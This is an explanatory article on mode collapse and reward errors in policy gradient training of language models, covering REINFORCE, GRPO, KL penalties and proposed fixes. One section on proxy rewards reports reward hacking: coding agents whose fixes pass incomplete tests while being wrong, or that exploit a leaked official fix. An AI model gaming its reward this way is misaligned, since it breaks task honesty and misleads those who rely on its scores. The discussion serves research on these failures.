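# Mode collapse and sensitivity to reward errors in policy gradient methods

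## Policy gradients, reward, and the two failures

Policy gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. In reinforcement learning, a model takes an action, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and the algorithm adjusts the model so that later actions score higher. In a policy gradient method, the model samples its actions from probabilities it computes, and the algorithm directly shifts those probabilities towards actions that scored well. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) described the basic version, REINFORCE, for networks of simple random units. Descendants of REINFORCE are now used to train language models. Some use scores from a second model that imitates human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF), and others use answers that a program can check (reinforcement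 learning with verifiable rewards, RLVR).

Two failures of policy gradient methods are common enough that each has its own literature. In mode collapse, a model that has several good answers available comes to give only one of them. In the second failure, the reward is slightly wrong, and the model's score can keep rising while its work gets worse. In both cases the algorithm is raising the average of a single number, the reward. Whether the failures have much else in common is less obvious and depends on how the training works.

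### Policies and expected return

A policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution. Given an input x, it assigns each possible output y a probability π(y|x). Neural networks usually compute these probabilities with the softmax function, which turns a list of unrestricted scores, called logits, into positive numbers that add up to one. For example, a prompt might have three possible replies, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 11.11, to get probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three doesn't change them. No output has a probability of exactly zero.

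Now suppose A and B are both correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The expected return is the average reward of outputs that the policy produces:

J = Σ p(o) r(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o and r(o) is its reward. The notation comes from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026), where an outcome is the end result, so two differently worded replies can count as one outcome. In the example, J is 0.665 + 0.245 = 0.91. Any other division of that 0.91 between A and B gives the same J, even if B gets almost none of it.

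### The REINFORCE update

To raise J, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters θ increases J fastest. The sum runs over every possible output, which for a language model is far too many to list. A short piece of calculus gets round this. The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇p(o) = p(o) ∇log p(o), and substituting it into the gradient of J yields

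∇J = Σ r(o) ∇p(o) = Σ p(o) r(o) ∇log p(o)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the policy, so we can estimate it by sampling. We draw an output, look up its reward, and move the parameters in the direction that makes that output more likely, with a step size proportional to the reward.

REINFORCE adds one refinement. Before multiplying, it subtracts a reference score b, the baseline:

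θ ← θ + α (r(o) − b) ∇log p(o)

Here α is the step size, and r(o) − b is the advantage, the amount by which the output's reward exceeded the reference. Subtracting b does not bias the update. Probabilities sum to one, so Σ p(o) b ∇log p(o) equals b times the gradient of 1, which is zero. Williams proved that the average update still points along the gradient of expected reward, provided that b does not depend on the output just drawn. The baseline does change the noise in the update. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that noise is worst when rewards are sparse, with samples scoring only 0 or 1.

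With a softmax over separate logits, a step on a sampled output raises that output's logit by α(r − b)(1 − p) and lowers every other output's logit by α(r − b) times its own probability. In the example, if the policy draws B, the baseline is 0.5 and α is 1, then B's logit rises by 0.378, A's falls by 0.333 and C's falls by 0.045. The new probabilities are 0.518 for A, 0.388 for B and 0.094 for C. A is as correct as B, and its probability falls only because the policy didn't draw it. The probability of C, which is wrong, rises slightly, and J falls from 0.910 to 0.906. Williams's guarantee covers only the average over many draws, so a single noisy update can lower J.

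Most language-model training with policy gradients extends the basic policy gradient in one of two ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a second network that learns to predict the baseline, and a clip that stops pushing a sampled action once its probability has moved a set distance from its value when the action was sampled. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network and samples a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The two correct answers get the same advantage whether they are copies of each other or different solutions. If all eight answers get the same reward, the group produces no update.

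### A whole reply as one choice

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the reply is the product of the token probabilities. In training on single replies, however, nothing outside the model intervenes between tokens, and the reward comes once, at the end. *REBEL* (2024) therefore treats the entire sequence as one "arm" of a bandit, the textbook problem of repeatedly choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. GRPO in effect does the same, since it gives every token in a reply the same advantage, whereas PPO estimates an advantage for each token.

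Reducing the problem to a one-step choice among outputs makes exact analysis possible, but it leaves out some features of fine-tuning a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different replies of 100 tokens, so no model keeps a separate logit for each. Replies share parameters, so an update that makes one more likely also makes others more likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, model this by giving each output a feature vector, so that an output's logit moves partly because of updates to other outputs with similar features. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) describes the same complication, a huge set of correlated actions, and adds that the starting model is a black box. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the designer cares about generalisation to prompts the model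 never trained on, which has no counterpart in a bandit.

Agents that run code or browse the web fit this picture even less well, since their later decisions depend on the results of earlier ones. Lambert expects that discounting, which weights near rewards above distant ones, may matter again for these agents, though almost no one uses it in ordinary RLHF.

Claims about which policies have the highest J mostly hold despite these gaps, because J depends only on the probabilities and rewards of outputs. Claims about the path training takes to those policies depend on the separate logits, so they need checking on real networks.

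### KL divergence

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a model that already writes well, the reference policy, and designers often want the trained policy to stay close to it. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

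Suppose the reference gives each of two outputs a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. Averaged over the policy, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Averaged over the reference, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. The two values differ because KL divergence is not symmetric. By convention, the first is called reverse KL and the second forward KL, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses these names.

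If the policy gives the second output zero probability, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is only ln 2, about 0.693.

Training usually applies the reverse version as a penalty, so the objective is expected reward minus β times the divergence. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the penalty for abandoning one of two equally likely outputs is 0.0007, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. According to Lambert, many RLVR systems turn the penalty off.

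### What counts as mode collapse

A mode is a distinct kind of good output, and mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates on one or a few modes even though others score as well or nearly as well. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on a graph-colouring puzzle with six valid solutions that all earn the same reward. They used a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation. Accuracy rose, and the correct answers converged on a single colouring.

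Researchers have to decide which differences between answers make a new mode. In their colouring puzzles, d'Aliberti and colleagues count each valid colouring as a mode. In their arithmetic puzzles, every correct reply reaches the same number, so they count different routes to it. They measure variety as the probability that two correct answers to the same prompt belong to different modes. An even spread over six modes scores 0.83. If one mode takes 95% of the correct answers and the other five take 1% each, the score falls to 0.10. Because the measure includes only correct answers, a model cannot raise it by making more mistakes.

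That restriction also excludes a harmless kind of concentration. A model that learns to multiply 17 by 24 should put nearly all its probability on 408. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) makes the same distinction. It classes moving probability from failed replies to successful ones as learning, and settling on a standard wording for one method as only standardisation. It defines collapse as probability becoming more concentrated among distinct valid methods that the initial policy used to a non-negligible degree.

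Entropy collapse is different from mode collapse, though the terms are often used interchangeably. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is, and training software typically logs the average entropy of the next-token choice. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes mode collapse as the suppression of equally valid alternatives, and in the same passage equates it with falling policy entropy. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a model writes a 100-token reply in which one early token picks one of six colourings at random and every other token is deterministic. Its average token entropy is ln 6 divided by 100, or about 0.018 nats, which looks like collapse on a training dashboard even though the model has kept all six modes. A model that always gives the same colouring but rephrases its explanation every time has high token entropy and only one mode.

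Yu and colleagues found logged token entropy just as unreliable in practice. One training method, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still scored 61% and 71% on a standard mathematics test at two model sizes. Failed replies also had higher token entropy than successful ones at all twelve trained endpoints they compared, so a model can lose entropy by making fewer mistakes. They ran each configuration only once, which weakens any ranking of the methods, but one case is enough to show that a model can have low entropy and still be competent.

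Some of the sameness in a finished model's outputs was there before reinforcement learning began. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked models for metaphors on just five topics. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained as an assistant, compared time to many different things when given a bare sentence to complete. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, 87% of its metaphors made time a river. In two other model families that they traced stage by stage, replies to open-ended questions were already close to paraphrases of one another after supervised tuning on example answers, before any reward was used, and later stages added only a little to the similarity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which follows three training lineages of the open model Olmo 3, shows that the same method reduced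 diversity by different amounts depending on the data used earlier in training. To tell whether policy gradients reduced variety, one therefore has to compare the same model on the same prompts before and after the reinforcement learning stage.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward error

The designer of a training run has a standard in mind, the true reward, but almost never has a formula for it, so training uses a proxy reward. Shang and colleagues define a reward error as any disagreement between the two rewards on a given input and output.

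In RLHF the proxy is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which reply they would prefer. Its scores can be wrong for text unlike anything in those comparisons. Lambert gives a mundane example in which a length limit cuts off the policy's replies, and the reward model's scores become unpredictable because it was not trained on such text. Engineers work round this by scoring only finished replies and penalising the rest.

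Reward errors also occur in RLVR, where a program checks the answer, because the check may be incomplete. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real software bugs on which an agent earns its reward if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. In one task from the data-analysis library pandas, a fix passed every test while ignoring one of the function's arguments, because no test exercised it. Of 1,854 distinct passing fixes in the audit, 26.1% were shown to be wrong by a working counterexample, and the status of another 37.3% remained unsettled. More than half of the tasks judged also had a test that rejects some correct fixes, for instance by demanding the exact wording of a warning that the bug report never gave. This figure is less certain than the 26.1%, because the auditors relied on language models to judge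 whether such an alternative fix was a reasonable reading of the report.

Unlike random noise, errors of this sort don't average out over many samples. A missing test accepts the same wrong program every time, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses, and models already write such programs before any reward has encouraged them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes reward hacking as a special case of wrongly accepted answers, in which the agent actively exploits a leak, such as a copy of the official fix on the internet, rather than passively benefiting from a gap in the tests.

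Let e(o) be the proxy reward for output o minus its true reward, and let p(o) be the probability that the policy produces o. The expected proxy reward then exceeds the expected true reward by Σ p(o) e(o), the policy's average error. Training changes p, so the same errors can average almost zero under the reference policy but have a large average under the trained policy.

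## The policy that the objective asks for

With unlimited samples, no noise and a model able to represent any distribution over replies, perfect training would end at the policy that exactly maximises the objective, which researchers call the target distribution. Real training falls short of this, but working out the target first separates two explanations of mode collapse. If the target gives nearly all its probability to one output, successful training produces collapse, and a better optimiser will only produce it sooner. If the target gives substantial probability to several outputs, the collapse must come from some imperfection in training.

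### Expected reward alone

The expected return J is linear in the output probabilities, so moving probability δ from one output to another changes J by δ times the difference between their rewards, however much probability either output already has. Moving probability from any lower-reward output to the highest-reward one therefore raises J. If a single output has the highest reward, J reaches its maximum only when that output has probability 1.

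A policy that maximises expected reward always gives the reply with the highest reward, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a near-tie. Suppose a prompt asks for a drink suggestion, the possible replies are "coffee" and "tea", and 51% of human raters prefer coffee. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). The difference in reward is therefore the logarithm of the odds of preference, so a 51 to 49 split gives a gap of ln(51/49) = 0.04. The policy still suggests coffee every time, just as it would if the split were 99 to 1. The reward model in this example contains no error, so the disappearance of tea comes entirely from the objective.

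Whether this is a fault depends on the question the model is asked. A model should not give wrong answers to arithmetic problems as often as people do, and Xiao and colleagues want a model's answers to match the proportions of people's preferences only where there is no single correct answer. Their example is a restaurant chain choosing between a new vegan dish and a new spicy meat dish, where a 90 to 10 preference and a 20 to 80 preference call for different menus.

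But when answers earn exactly the same reward, as the six valid colourings of the graph puzzle do, J is the same however the policy divides its probability among them. The objective therefore neither requires nor discourages collapse onto one of them, and the outcome depends on the path that training takes. Such ties are very common in RLVR, where every correct answer typically earns 1. They are very rare in RLHF, because a reward model outputs real numbers and one reply nearly always scores slightly higher than the rest.

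### The optimum with a KL penalty

Adding the usual reverse KL penalty makes the objective curved, which gives it a single optimum. Write π₀ for the reference policy and R(y) for the reward of reply y. The objective for one prompt is

L = Σ π(y) [R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

Now define a new distribution G by multiplying each reference probability by e^(R/β) and dividing by the total, ζ, so that the results sum to one:

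G(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / ζ

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) + β ln π₀(y) = β ln G(y) + β ln ζ. Substituting this into L leaves

L = β ln ζ − β KL(π‖G)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is highest when π equals G. So G is the target distribution, and increasing the penalised objective is equivalent to reducing the reverse KL divergence from the policy to G.

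This formula predates the current argument about collapse. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, 2022) describes fine-tuning as approximating a distribution fixed in advance. In this view, the reference policy is a prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and G is the posterior.

If replies A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0, their target probabilities at β = 1 are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. At β = 0.1, the probability of the wrong reply C falls to about five in a million, and A and B have probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. A is 2.7 times as likely as B in the reference and in both targets.

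*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised objective is strictly concave, so it has exactly one maximiser, and that this maximiser gives nonzero probability to every output if the reference does. The paper concludes that a policy trained this way cannot collapse to a few outputs. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion, because the nonzero probabilities can be negligibly small.

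### How the odds depend on β

Dividing G(y₁) by G(y₂) cancels ζ, so the odds between any two outputs depend on nothing else in the distribution:

G(y₁)/G(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] × e^((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

GX-Chen and colleagues base their account of mode collapse on this ratio. If the reference gives two outputs the same probability, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward output e^100 times as likely as the other, or about 2.7 × 10^43 times (they print 2.6 × 10^43). By the concavity theorem, the other output still has nonzero probability, but in practice sampling would almost certainly never produce it.

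In the drinks example, with a reference that suggests coffee and tea equally often, the target matches the human split of 51 to 49 at β = 1, but it is 60 to 40 at β = 0.1 and about 98 to 2 at β = 0.01. Xiao and colleagues note that a KL penalty reproduces people's preferences exactly only if β is 1 and the reference is uniform over valid replies, and no pretrained language model is uniform.

If the two outputs earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 for any β, so their odds in the target equal their odds in the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. The reference made one correct output 15 times as likely as another, and so did the trained policy. Lowering β moves probability away from wrong answers but doesn't change the odds between a rare correct answer and a common one.

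The target in RLVR is therefore only as narrow as the starting model. The odds between two modes, each summed over all its wordings, also stay the same, so if a model starts with six colourings in equal proportion, so does its target. GX-Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that equal verifiable rewards tend to specify a target concentrated on one region. Their proof supports this only when the reference model already strongly favours one correct answer, a condition they state in the body of the paper.

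Their own language-model experiment suggests that the target distribution does not fully explain the collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 otherwise. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The target distribution would keep the base model's odds between the two numbers, so it predicts a single answer only if those odds were already extreme. It cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, for which drift between equally rewarded outputs during training is a more likely cause.

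When outputs differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely in the target. In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, one output has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference, and a better one has a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely in the target when the reward gap equals β times the gap in log probability, which gives β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. At β = 0.15, the worse output is more likely by about 1.3 to 1. At β = 0.10, the better one is more likely by 1.8 to 1, and at β = 0.01, by about ten billion to 1. In their simulations, the policy's more likely output changed from the worse one to the better one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts.

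Only a narrow range of β therefore gives both outputs substantial probability, and that range differs for each pair of outputs, but a training run uses one β for every prompt. Raising β also weakens the exponential's suppression of bad outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues found that policies trained at high β covered more of the good answers but also gave more probability to poor ones.

Xiao and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which the reference outweighs the reward. If the reference model's probabilities for two replies are in a ratio of 99 to 1 and their rewards are nearly equal, the optimal policy at β = 1 keeps the ratio at about 99 to 1. They call this preference collapse. To see whether the conditions for it occur, they sampled pairs of replies to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined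 probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

They suspect that reply length explains part of the imbalance, since each extra token multiplies a reply's probability by another number below one. Preference collapse between two particular texts therefore does not establish collapse between the opinions in them. One reply may be a million times less likely than another because it is a few dozen tokens longer, but the opinion it expresses may still be common, since there are far more ways to word it at that length.

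### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

Another, more popular explanation attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering, based on the example of fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Reverse KL heavily penalizes putting probability where the distribution has almost none, so the best-fitting curve sits on one peak. Forward KL heavily penalizes missing places where the distribution has plenty of probability, so the best-fitting curve stretches over both peaks and the low-probability region between them.

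Both results are compromises because a single bell curve can't have two humps. When GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a separate adjustable probability for every point, both directions recovered both humps. A policy that can match its target therefore has the same optimum in both directions. If G is missing a mode, a policy that matches G perfectly will miss it too.

There is a second source of confusion. The penalty measures distance from the reference policy, whereas the divergence that training reduces is the one to G. Replacing the reverse penalty with a forward one, KL(π₀‖π), does not turn training into the reduction of a forward KL to some target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, no fixed distribution plays that role. The forward penalty has an optimum of its own:

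G′(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two outputs with equal rewards again keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference.

When rewards are unequal, the forward penalty concentrates the policy less than the reverse penalty does. In the drinks example with an even reference, β = 0.01 gives coffee 89% under the forward penalty and 98% under the reverse. At β = 0.001, tea still has 1.2% under the forward penalty, while coffee would lead by about 10^17 to 1 under the reverse. For small β, the forward penalty shrinks the losing output's share roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially in 1/β. The direction of the penalty therefore matters, though at the common setting of β = 0.001 the forward optimum is still close to a single answer. Wrong answers also keep more probability under the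 forward penalty. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the wrong one keeps about a thousandth of its reference probability at β = 0.001.

Several recent papers keep the traditional view that reverse KL causes mode collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that GRPO and its relatives are susceptible to collapse because they minimise a reverse KL. Computing forward KL exactly would require samples from the target distribution, which can't be drawn directly, so the paper approximates it within each group of sampled answers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses the α-divergences, which run from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1, and reports that the forward end keeps more of the original model's diversity but loses some precision. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connect the standard use of reverse KL with a common pattern in RLVR, where single-answer accuracy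 rises while Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, falls.

GX-Chen and colleagues' argument does not refute the first two proposals, which change how a policy approaches its target, because it assumes that the policy can represent the target exactly and that training reaches it. Real models share parameters across replies and stop training early, so they have to compromise. The direction of the divergence affects which compromise they reach, though the labels for the two directions don't reliably predict it.

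*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) studies a student model that imitates a teacher's next-token probabilities. As the teacher's distribution becomes flat, reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL, and both make the student more random than the teacher, whereas mode-seeking would make it less random. In the paper's experiments on large language models, reverse KL did not raise average randomness, so the flat case probably describes only some contexts.

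Changing the divergence in the penalty doesn't remove the influence of the reference either. Xiao and colleagues consider all f-divergence penalties, which include both directions of KL. For each, the optimal probability is still the reference probability multiplied by some function of the reward, so a lopsided reference gives a lopsided target.

What a training run optimises also depends on how the software estimates the penalty. For each sampled token, GRPO code adds q − 1 − ln q to its loss, where q is the token's reference probability divided by its current probability. This equals the reverse KL on average, but the software differentiates the formula without accounting for how changing the policy changes which tokens it samples. The resulting gradient has the same average as −q ∇ln π. Because q is π₀/π, averaging this over the policy's tokens is the same as averaging −∇ln π over the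 reference's tokens, which for a single next-token choice gives the gradient of the forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO may have been using a forward penalty by accident.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how much this matters by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They compared two estimators of the KL, each applied in either the reward or the loss. Of the four combinations, only subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward gives an unbiased gradient for the intended objective. It trained stably and produced better models, both on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training domain. GRPO's version was biased but stable, and the other two made training unstable or caused it to fail. The exponential formula for G therefore matches the objective that most papers write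 down, but a default GRPO run optimises towards something closer to the forward-penalised optimum.

### Two replacement targets

If the target distribution is too narrow, one remedy is to replace it. Sinha and colleagues do this by dividing each reward by the output's current probability, which makes the optimal probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two other proposals are based directly on the penalised optimum.

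GX-Chen and colleagues' method is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for a good reward, and in each batch picks as the anchor z the good reply that the reference finds most likely. Every other good reply y then receives a new reward:

R̄(y) = R(z) + β [ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y)]

Replies below the threshold keep their old rewards. For a good reply, putting R̄ into the formula for G cancels π₀(y) and leaves π₀(z) e^(R(z)/β), which is the same for every good reply. So the new target gives every good reply the same probability and follows the ordinary penalised formula for the rest. The bonuses are tiny. At β = 0.001, a correct reply 15 times less likely than the anchor under π₀ gets an extra 0.0027 in reward.

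Among high-scoring replies, MARA in effect stops the KL penalty from favoring those that are more likely under the reference model. This includes replies that score highly because of a reward error, which the penalty can otherwise give some protection against.

Xiao and colleagues start from the opposite end. They fix the target they want, with probabilities proportional to e^R as in the Bradley–Terry model, and solve for the penalty that produces it. Let f(π) be an unknown bonus that depends on an output's probability, and maximise Σ πᵢ (rᵢ + f(πᵢ)). At the optimum, rᵢ plus the derivative of π f(π) must be the same for all outputs, since otherwise moving probability would help. The desired target requires rᵢ = ln πᵢ plus a constant. The derivative of π f(π) must therefore be −ln π plus a constant, and integrating gives

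f(π) = −ln π + a + b/π

The constants a and b add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so they don't affect which policy is optimal. The remaining term, −ln π, averages to the policy's entropy. Preference-matching RLHF therefore maximizes expected reward plus an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

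To compare these targets, suppose that the reference suggests tea 90% of the time and coffee 10%, while 51% of people prefer coffee.

| Objective | Coffee's share at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Expected reward only | 100% |
| Reverse KL penalty, β = 1 | 10% |
| Reverse KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 14% |
| Reverse KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 86% |
| Reverse KL penalty, β = 0.001 | over 99.99% |
| Preference matching | 51% |
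| MARA, both replies above the threshold | 50% |

A β of about 0.018 would also give an even split here, but a prompt with a different reference split would need a different β.

MARA's clearest success is the task of choosing 1 or 2. With both directions of the KL penalty, many of its runs gave the two numbers in nearly equal proportions while earning close to the full reward. The results on open-ended text are more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts against one reward model and tested it with another. On the test reward, GRPO scored 1.32 and the two MARA versions 1.45 and 1.60, with standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.0 for the untrained model, 4.0 for GRPO, and 4.1 and 4.6 for MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. Only the version with the forward penalty clearly differed from the others. By one measure,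 every trained model's answers varied less in meaning than the untrained model's, and MARA did no better than the alternatives.

Adding MARA to an existing system for generating drug molecules raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules on both tasks and at both quality thresholds. On the first task, at the looser threshold, the number rose from 6,569 to 6,834. The molecules were not more varied in structure. The number of structurally distinct groups fell from 67 to 59 on the first task, with a spread between runs of up to 8. The project's web page describes the method as improving diversity with no loss in quality, which fits the number task better than the molecules.

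Preference matching at first worked poorly on text. Xiao and colleagues report perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is effectively choosing between at each step. On OPT-1.3B it was about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,343 after plain preference matching, whose output did not read as natural language. The uniform reference is probably the cause. Almost every sequence of tokens is nonsense, and a uniform reference gives each one as much initial weight as a sensible reply. A nonsense reply that scores 10 points lower than a sensible one is about 22,000 times less likely, but if there are a million such replies for every sensible one, the model will mostly write nonsense.

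Their working version applies the entropy bonus only to text whose likelihood under the reference model exceeds a threshold α, and uses the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. To test it, they sampled two replies per prompt and measured the KL divergence between the trained model's preference distribution over the pair and the reward model's. The divergence fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. These figures use the most favourable value of β for each model. On Llama-2-7B at β = 0.1, the best result was 1.33, against 1.53 for standard RLHF, a reduction of 13%, compared with 29% at the most favourable β.

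The 2.23 is also a weak baseline because the standard run had hardly moved from the reference policy at β = 1. Its score mostly reflects how badly an almost unchanged model agrees with the reward model on pairs of texts. The Llama-2-7B run that scored 1.57 matched the reward model more closely, but its average reply also grew from 108 tokens to 254, and its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

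## How gradient updates favour outputs that are already likely

Expected return doesn't depend on how a policy divides its probability among equally rewarded outputs. But even with exact gradients, the policy tends to end training more concentrated on one output than it began, because the update contains a factor of p(o), the probability of output o.

### The softmax update

Give each output its own logit z(o). Raising z(i) slightly raises p(i) at the rate p(i)(1 − p(i)) and lowers every other p(k) at the rate p(k)p(i). Adding up the effects on J = Σ p(o) r(o) gives

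∂J/∂z(i) = p(i) [r(i) − J] = p(i) a(i)

where a(i) is the advantage with J itself as the baseline. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, each logit rises at the rate p(i) a(i). REINFORCE has the same average, because the policy draws output i a fraction p(i) of the time and each draw pushes in proportion to the advantage. An output that the policy draws twice as often gets twice the push.

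The logarithm of the ratio p(i)/p(j) is just z(i) − z(j), since the softmax total cancels. Sinha and colleagues therefore obtain

d/dt ln[p(i)/p(j)] = p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j)

For two outputs with equal rewards, the right-hand side is their common advantage multiplied by p(i) − p(j). If both are better than the policy's average, the likelier one pulls further ahead. If both are worse, the advantage is negative, so the likelier one falls faster and the two move closer together. *G2RPO* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for GRPO, where one correct answer eventually dominates the others, while the probabilities of wrong answers even out. Two correct answers with exactly equal probabilities would stay equal, but random sampling always creates a small difference between them, which then grows.

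### Two correct answers and one wrong one

Suppose outputs A and B are correct and earn 1, C is wrong and earns 0, and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected reward J is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives update signals of 0.10 for A, 0.06 for B and −0.16 for C. The log-ratio of A's probability to B's therefore grows at 0.04 per unit of time, even though A and B earn the same reward.

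The growth slows, however, as training removes the wrong answer. A correct answer's advantage is 1 − J, which here is just p(C), so the log-ratio grows at the rate p(C) × [p(A) − p(B)], which falls towards zero as p(C) does. Sinha and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a growing p(i) strengthens its own signal even if the advantage stays constant, but the advantage shrinks towards zero as the policy improves.

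We can work out how far A gets. Let d be A's share of the correct answers minus B's, which is 0.25 at the start, and write s for p(C)(1 − p(C)). The log-ratio of A to B rises at the rate s d, and the log-odds of a correct answer rise at the rate s(3 + d²)/2. Dividing one rate by the other cancels s, and integrating gives a fixed relation between accuracy and the split:

(1 − p(C))/p(C) = 225 d³/(1 − d²)²

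The constant 225 comes from the starting point. The table shows points along this path. One unit of time is roughly one exact update with a step size of 1.

| Wrong answers | A's share of correct answers | Time, plain gradient | Time, with GRPO's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 79% | 63 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 570 | 35 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 5,300 | 107 |

Under the plain gradient, cutting B's share by another factor of ten takes about a hundred times longer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as errors become rare, and this cancels part of the slowdown. The division multiplies every logit's rate of change by the same factor, so the logits follow the same path faster. These GRPO times assume very large groups. A group of 8 or 16 answers produces no update when all of them are correct, so a real run would slow down sooner.

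### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm. This is nearly right for the three-output example with exact gradients, separate logits and an objective of expected return alone. The ratio of A's probability to B's has no upper limit, though it can take a very long time to grow. Their stronger claim, that the argument holds even when all rewards are equal, is wrong, because equal rewards make every advantage zero and the policy does not change.

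The result also depends on the algorithm. The paper's abstract gives a rule in which log-ratios change in proportion to the difference in reward, which is not the equation that the paper proves. It is the rule for the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for the small effect of a logit change on the probability of a rare output. The ordinary gradient is a matrix F times the list of rewards, where F has p(i)(1 − p(i)) on its diagonal and −p(i)p(j) elsewhere. F is also the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, and the natural gradient multiplies by its inverse. The two cancel, and each logit rises at the rate r(i), up to a constant shared by all of them. Then

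d/dt ln[p(i)/p(j)] = r(i) − r(j)

The natural gradient keeps the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outputs constant. In the example, A and B would stay at 5 to 3 while C fell to 0.01% in about 8 units of time. After time t, each probability is proportional to its starting value times e^(r t), which is the KL-penalised target with β = 1/t. The policy therefore still collapses onto a single output when the rewards differ slightly.

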